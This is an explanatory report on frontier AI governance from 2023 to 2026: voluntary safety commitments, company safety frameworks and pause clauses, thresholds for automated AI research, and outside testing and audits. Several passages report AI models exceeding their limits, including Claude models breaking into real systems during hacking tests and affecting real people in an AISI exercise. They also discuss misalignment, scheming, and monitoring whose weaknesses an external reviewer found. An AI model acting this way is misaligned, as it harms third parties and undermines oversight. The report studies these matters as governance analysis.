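### Who met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check, because it specified a document and a deadline. Companies were to publish by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, shows which companies had done so by March.

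| Status in March 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework within weeks of the deadline, if xAI's draft counts, as had Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. The promise made in Seoul did not prompt all twelve, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policies to September 2023, eight months before the promise.

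The signatories had also promised more than publishing a document. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which METR counted as having published.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed the same six companies as having published nothing. One of them was Zhipu AI, whose open-weight model GLM-5.3 showed strong cyberattack abilities in 2026. The Seoul commitments were unusual because both Chinese and Western developers had signed them, but they included no way to enforce them.

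### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised three times to report on its most advanced models: at the White House, under a voluntary G7 code, and at Seoul. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of those promises. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report would follow.

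Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing its tests for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Google found that the model had improved significantly at hacking but had not yet reached a dangerous level. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of a breach of trust.

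In April, a Google product manager said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow once the model was ready for full production. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google said in August that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Britain's AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. Google then told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its public release.

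The "experimental" label is a weak defence. Google had offered the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users, and by advertising that it beat rival models, Google had nearly conceded that the White House promise covered it. Google has a better case on timing because neither the White House nor the Seoul text set a deadline for the report, though publishing it three weeks late may still have defeated the purpose of the promise.

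Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend. At Seoul it had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments helped to assess its models, but for months it would not tell reporters whether any government had tested this one. PauseAI made the same distinction. It said Google had violated the spirit of its promise on risk assessment and explicitly violated the one on outside testers. Google probably did not breach its commitments by giving AISI the model late, because companies had agreed to consider outside tests only "as appropriate", though tests that begin after a release cannot inform the decision to release.

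Other companies also reported late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool 22 days before publishing a safety report on it. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was not a frontier model because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August.

### The promises of 2026

The next large set of promises, made at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, did not restrict releases. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

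In the Delhi commitments, the companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. According to The Asia Group, a consultancy, the usage information is due by the next AI summit, and companies are expected to report progress through the scheme already used for the G7 code. The commitments therefore have a deadline and a place to report, which the White House promises lacked. But a company could keep both Delhi promises and still release a dangerous model without testing it for misuse.

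In September 2026, after a series of AI security incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. The plan goes further than the 2023 promises on oversight, though the companies still answer to their own boards. President Donald Trump called the pact "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the one-page text contains no consequences for a company that ignores it.

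Think tanks disagreed about how much the pact mattered. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten further principles in Britain, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

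### What can give a promise force

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working". Even without a regulator, a company that breaks a commitment may face trouble from the public, its staff, the courts or its customers.

Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to keep a promise only if people are likely enough to notice a breach. Suppose breaking a promise saves a company $10 million, and exposure would cost it $50 million in lost trust and business. The company can then expect to gain from breaking the promise if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Anyone who looks can tell when a company hasn't published a promised framework, but outsiders may never learn that it skipped a security check. Concern for reputation should therefore do more to make companies keep promises to publish documents than promises about what happens inside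 the company.

The parliamentarians' letter worked to a degree in the Gemini case. In April 2025 Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether governments had tested the model. After the letter, Google told TIME that AISI had tested it and named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The public got information that Google had promised at Seoul, but only five months after the model became available.

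Staff can see breaches that outsiders cannot. The whistleblower's account of GPT-4o's testing became public only after the launch. In September 2026 Duball summarised a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, the incident that set off the latest round of promises. In both cases employees helped expose a problem but did not prevent it. Non-disparagement agreements can make employees less likely to expose problems at all.

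Under US consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include breaking a promise to them. In 2012 it reached a settlement with Facebook over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A similar case against an AI company would need a specific claim that was false and that mattered to customers. A false claim to have tested a model for weapons risks might qualify, but a claim to "generally" support a safety team would be hard to prove false. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

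There is no well-known case of the FTC enforcing the White House or Seoul promises. After the September 2026 meeting, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC. Private plaintiffs who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack alleged a breach of a computer-access law, which gave them a firmer basis than a voluntary promise would have.

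Governments also buy AI, and could make a supplier's promises part of its contract. A company that then skipped a test or withheld a report could lose the sale or owe damages, without any new industry-wide law. The White House commitments of 2023 include no such condition. Government customers may not want one. In its dispute with Anthropic over military use, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

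## Safety frameworks and promises to pause

At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but each was free to decide what its own would contain. A framework lets a company decide how it will handle a dangerous model before it has one and is under pressure to launch it. The hardest promise to keep is to stop if safeguards are not ready, and several companies have since weakened it.

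### From a named danger to a halt

METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared twelve of them in December 2025. A complete framework has five steps:

1. The company names a danger. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger serious.
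3. It tests its models, usually before release and during training, and tries to draw out their full abilities.
4. If a model has reached the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights.
5. If those safeguards are not ready, it halts the model's release or its development.

Many frameworks lacked some of these steps. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Cohere, a Canadian developer, gave neither thresholds nor conditions for halting.

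### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic took its model Claude Opus 4 through these steps in spring 2025. It had set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons capable of mass killing and use them.

Testing for this is difficult. Anthropic had tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

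Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Long laboratory trials should give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Separate programs called classifiers screened what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked material about weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights. Because the safeguards were ready, it did not need to pause, and it released Opus 4 on 22 May.

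Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard it was about to apply. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, rather than from theft. This is plausible, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or relaxed a requirement it was about to miss.

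Opus 4 was also an easy case because the safeguards were affordable. A precaution is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the model is dangerous. If that harm is $1 billion, safeguards costing $10 million are worth applying when the chance is above 1%, but a delay costing $500 million is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50%. An ambiguous test result can therefore justify a classifier much more easily than a halt.

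### Who decides, and by what measure

The table compares Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The information on who makes decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | Who decides | Threshold for help with weapons | If a rival releases first |
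|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Significantly" helps people with basic training | Must delay only in limited situations |
| OpenAI | Leadership, which can override its Safety Advisory Group | "Meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | May relax its requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear who could halt a release apart from executives | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Its safeguards may depend on what others adopt |
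| Meta | Senior managers | "Uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | The ability may no longer count as unique |

None of the four weapons thresholds includes a number. If 20% of novices completed a laboratory task without a model and 30% completed it with one, a company could decide that the difference was meaningful or that it wasn't. The executives who make that judgement are also responsible for the company's revenue.

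As an additional check, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve going ahead if the company's case for doing so relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already creating the risk. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of the company's directors. For other decisions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer inform the board and the trust afterwards.

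The baseline for comparison can matter as much as the adjective in a threshold. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 does not affect whether OpenAI's model has reached the threshold. Under Meta's wording, a model may no longer count as dangerous once another company offers the same ability. If every company reasoned this way, one company's careless release of a dangerous model would allow the others to release models with the same ability.

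### How Anthropic's pause clause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The wording on stopping changed as follows.

| Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards |
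| 3.4, July 2026 | On its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

PC Gamer quoted the 2023 wording when it reported the change, and the 2025 wording appears at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic broke with the earlier wording in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second list. In April it added that it might still pause in situations its specific commitments do not cover. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

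Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to outsiders. It said that governments had moved slowly and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to implement some safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition".

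Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In Gan's race model, a lab that slowed down alone still reduced the risk, so it is not obvious that a lone pause would make things worse. Anthropic's conclusion depends on how much its own research and influence are worth, and an AI company is poorly placed to judge that impartially.

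Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it changed the promise openly before reaching the higher levels. It could instead have defined those levels so loosely that it would always comply. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. A promise that can be withdrawn for this reason gives outsiders little protection in the cases that matter most to them.

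By Anthropic's account, the old policy led it to develop better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. A company may therefore work harder on safeguards because it has made a launch conditional on them, even if it would eventually drop that condition.

### Two outside assessments

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes AI risk management.

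Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect the comparison with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

The easiest improvements were in governance, where a company that copied the best existing practices would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Appointing a senior executive responsible for risk requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its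 commitments.

Like the audit of the White House promises, the study assessed documents rather than conduct. It also came out before Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy with version 3.

The Future of Life Institute's index covered more than safety frameworks. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each reviewer weighted as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

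| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI received a C+ in the previous edition and missed it this time by about 0.02 points. The overall grade is also a poor measure of the quality of a company's safety framework, because only four of the 37 indicators concern these frameworks. Others cover matters such as user privacy and military work.

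The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers found no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who have both warned publicly about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

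These objections apply most to the grades. A panel less worried about extinction might have given less weight to "existential safety", the area in which every company did worst or joint worst. Judging whether companies weakened their pause pledges depends much less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, which plainly differ in Anthropic's case.

### "We will pause if others do"

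In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these statements applied only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms.

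Anthropic's policy also contains conditional promises, which are more specific. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must delay in two situations:

- **It is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
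- **Its rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

These promises count as commitments because Anthropic could break them. If it had a clear lead and released a highly capable model without a strong safety argument, an employee with access to the evidence could show that it had broken its promise. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead does not require rivals to do anything.

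But Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it never defines a "significant" lead. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The condition that every rival be careful gets harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. If each of five competitors has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of safety, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 33%.

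A conditional promise makes sense as a proposal to coordinate. In the earlier two-lab example, labs that bore little of the harm did better if both waited than if both released, but a lab that waited alone did worst. A lab that offers to wait only if its rival does avoids the worst outcome and keeps the best joint outcome possible. A lab can therefore sincerely want a pause while insisting that another lab pause too.

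Conditional promises to pause do not produce a pause by themselves. If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or both carry on. To pause together, they need a start date, a definition of what must stop, and someone both trust to check. In their 2026 statements, the companies did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would rule on disputes.

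A sceptic can argue that the statements are neither commitments nor proposals. A company that never intended to pause could make them just as easily, because it would expect the condition never to be met, so the statements don't show that a company intends to pause. They may still have some political value, since a government that wanted to negotiate a pause could hold the companies to them.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is a real commitment, but it is narrow and outsiders can hardly check it. The companies' broader statements about a worldwide pause are closer to support for an agreement that somebody else would have to draft. They would become proposals if the companies published terms and invited rivals to sign.

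### Crossing the research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

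Doubling the pace means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better algorithms each triple what a developer can achieve in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the year's gain is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant.

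Anthropic's confidence that it was below the threshold fell during the year. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview judged that the threshold had not been crossed, but with less confidence than for any previous model. The company withheld Mythos Preview from general release for reasons outside this policy. In August, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

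*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through the documents for Anthropic's share sale. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the company's expected pace as well as on a single model.

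METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared five days before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

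Even a numerical threshold therefore left room for doubt, because estimates of the acceleration fell on both sides of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, only just "less than a factor of 2". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

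Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. But it was sensible to base the decision on a forecast, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waits for them may act too late.

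Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and outperform outside participants in its reward programme at finding jailbreaks. It must also publish its progress and submit it to outside review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed its jailbreak-finding goal on 6 October, and METR was already reviewing its reports.

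The more demanding measures are among the recommendations that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. They include showing that neither its own employees, including the chief executive, nor even attackers backed by leading states could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The promises to delay could still apply, but only if Anthropic found that it was well ahead or that all its relevant rivals had strong safeguards.

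Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic had crossed it without the required safeguards, it would have had to stop training or deploying the model, or change the policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

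## What companies disclosed and who could check it

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model's risks comes from the company that built it, so it matters what the company chooses to report and whether anyone else can check it. For example, only Anthropic and a few people at METR saw the evidence on AI's acceleration of research, and everyone else had to rely on their account.

### Disclosure, outside testing and audit

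Disclosure means a company reports on its own models. Outside testing means another body runs a model and reports what it measured. An audit means another body examines the company's evidence and judges whether the company's claim holds. Anthropic's record in 2026 includes examples of all three.

A company can disclose things that outsiders would struggle to discover. In August, Anthropic revealed that its classifiers for dangerous requests had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

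A company can leave an awkward result out of its own report more easily than out of someone else's. Britain's AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published this result on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

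Auditors can find errors that no test of the model would expose. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it did so because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

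Preparing for an outside check can also uncover problems. By searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and it disclosed them in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August, after they gathered transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

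A company that discloses an incident also gets to interpret it first. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents like these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

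### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Each card would be a page or two long and state what a model was for and how its accuracy varied between groups of people. Their examples covered a program that detects smiles and one that detects abusive comments. The format suits a model built for one task better than a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list all its uses.

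OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and focused on the model's dangers. More than 50 outside experts had tested the model. One group, which later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The result was reassuring, but the card disclosed that the group could not fine-tune the model and had tested a slightly different version from the one OpenAI released.

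Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, and cards for some later models run to hundreds of pages. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the public learns little from these cards about models used only internally. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap. They cover a period rather than a launch, and the August 2026 edition, at 186 pages, has a section on unreleased models. Readers can question more claims in a longer document, but they still cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot use.

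A card also helps less if the company publishes it late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1. Google had called its model "experimental", and OpenAI had said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Each company decided for itself whether the label applied, after customers already had the model.

### What the transparency index measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one point each. They cover what went into a model (data, labour and computing), the model itself, and how people use it after release. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced the first edition, which covered ten companies. For the second, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on themselves, and the developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. *The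 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and latest edition.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
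| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a fall in openness. That is probably right, but the drop in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates it. The third edition added four companies that all scored 32 or less (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) and no longer included some open developers from the second. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points rather than 18.

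Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so some of the six points may reflect stricter marking. But that is unlikely to explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37 while IBM gained 31 under the same rules.

The index measures whether a company discloses information, not whether that information is true or the model is safe. IBM's score shows that a company can satisfy nearly all the indicators and stay in business. However, IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it has fewer secrets that rivals want.

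### What outside testers were allowed to see

Three organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models: METR, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, test major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements in 2026. These agreements are voluntary and do not let a government institute veto a release, though it can warn a company about what it finds.

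METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a tester may depend on the developer. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days, could see the model's reasoning, and ran a few of its own tasks. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

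Short tests are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 100, a tester who made 43 runs, as AISI did with Mythos 5, would have about a 65% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A company with millions of users would see it constantly if it checked for misbehaviour.

Testers have also studied how companies use AI internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside the companies. METR asked whether these agents might start running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR examined all four companies over the same four weeks, so it did not have to compare results that each company had produced in its own way.

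The terms of outside checks varied a good deal, even between METR's own.

| Check | What the outsiders saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | The model through an API, and answers from Anthropic | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| METR's review of misalignment risk (October 2026) | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
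| METR's review of automated research (November 2026) | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so |
| Review of a DeepMind safety case (April 2026) | Mainly published documents | DeepMind could comment on a draft |

Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing that METR staff would get "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details, but it can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

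Anthropic's loss of the veto matters even though the company had not used it on METR's October review. When a company can suppress reviews, readers cannot rule out that it withheld a harsher one, so a run of published reviews that all find low risk is weaker evidence than it seems.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic prepared a revised version within three weeks.

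The review of October 2026 dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of the danger from "very low" to "low". Its argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had three main supports:

- The models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic had failed to notice was unlikely, and the harm to expect from the misalignment it knew about was low.
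- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it, though the report was less confident about this if the misalignment was both unknown and present in everything the model did.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because of the first support, since they thought the models of July 2026 were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They had much less faith in the other two supports. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

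This is less reassuring than the shared rating of "low" suggests, because companies are working to make models more capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 50% chance that a model this capable is misaligned, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. The overall risk is 0.5%. If a later model has a 60% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 15%. A company with strong evidence on all three points could lose one and still argue that the risk is low. If its only strong evidence is that the model isn't capable enough, it needs better evidence on alignment and safeguards before its models improve.

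METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, readers of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the safeguards.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report. METR could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly or left something out of the internal version too. Anthropic suggested changes, and METR made some minor ones without altering its conclusions.

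### Reviewing a safety case from outside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers, who had limited contact with DeepMind, each spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months and wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

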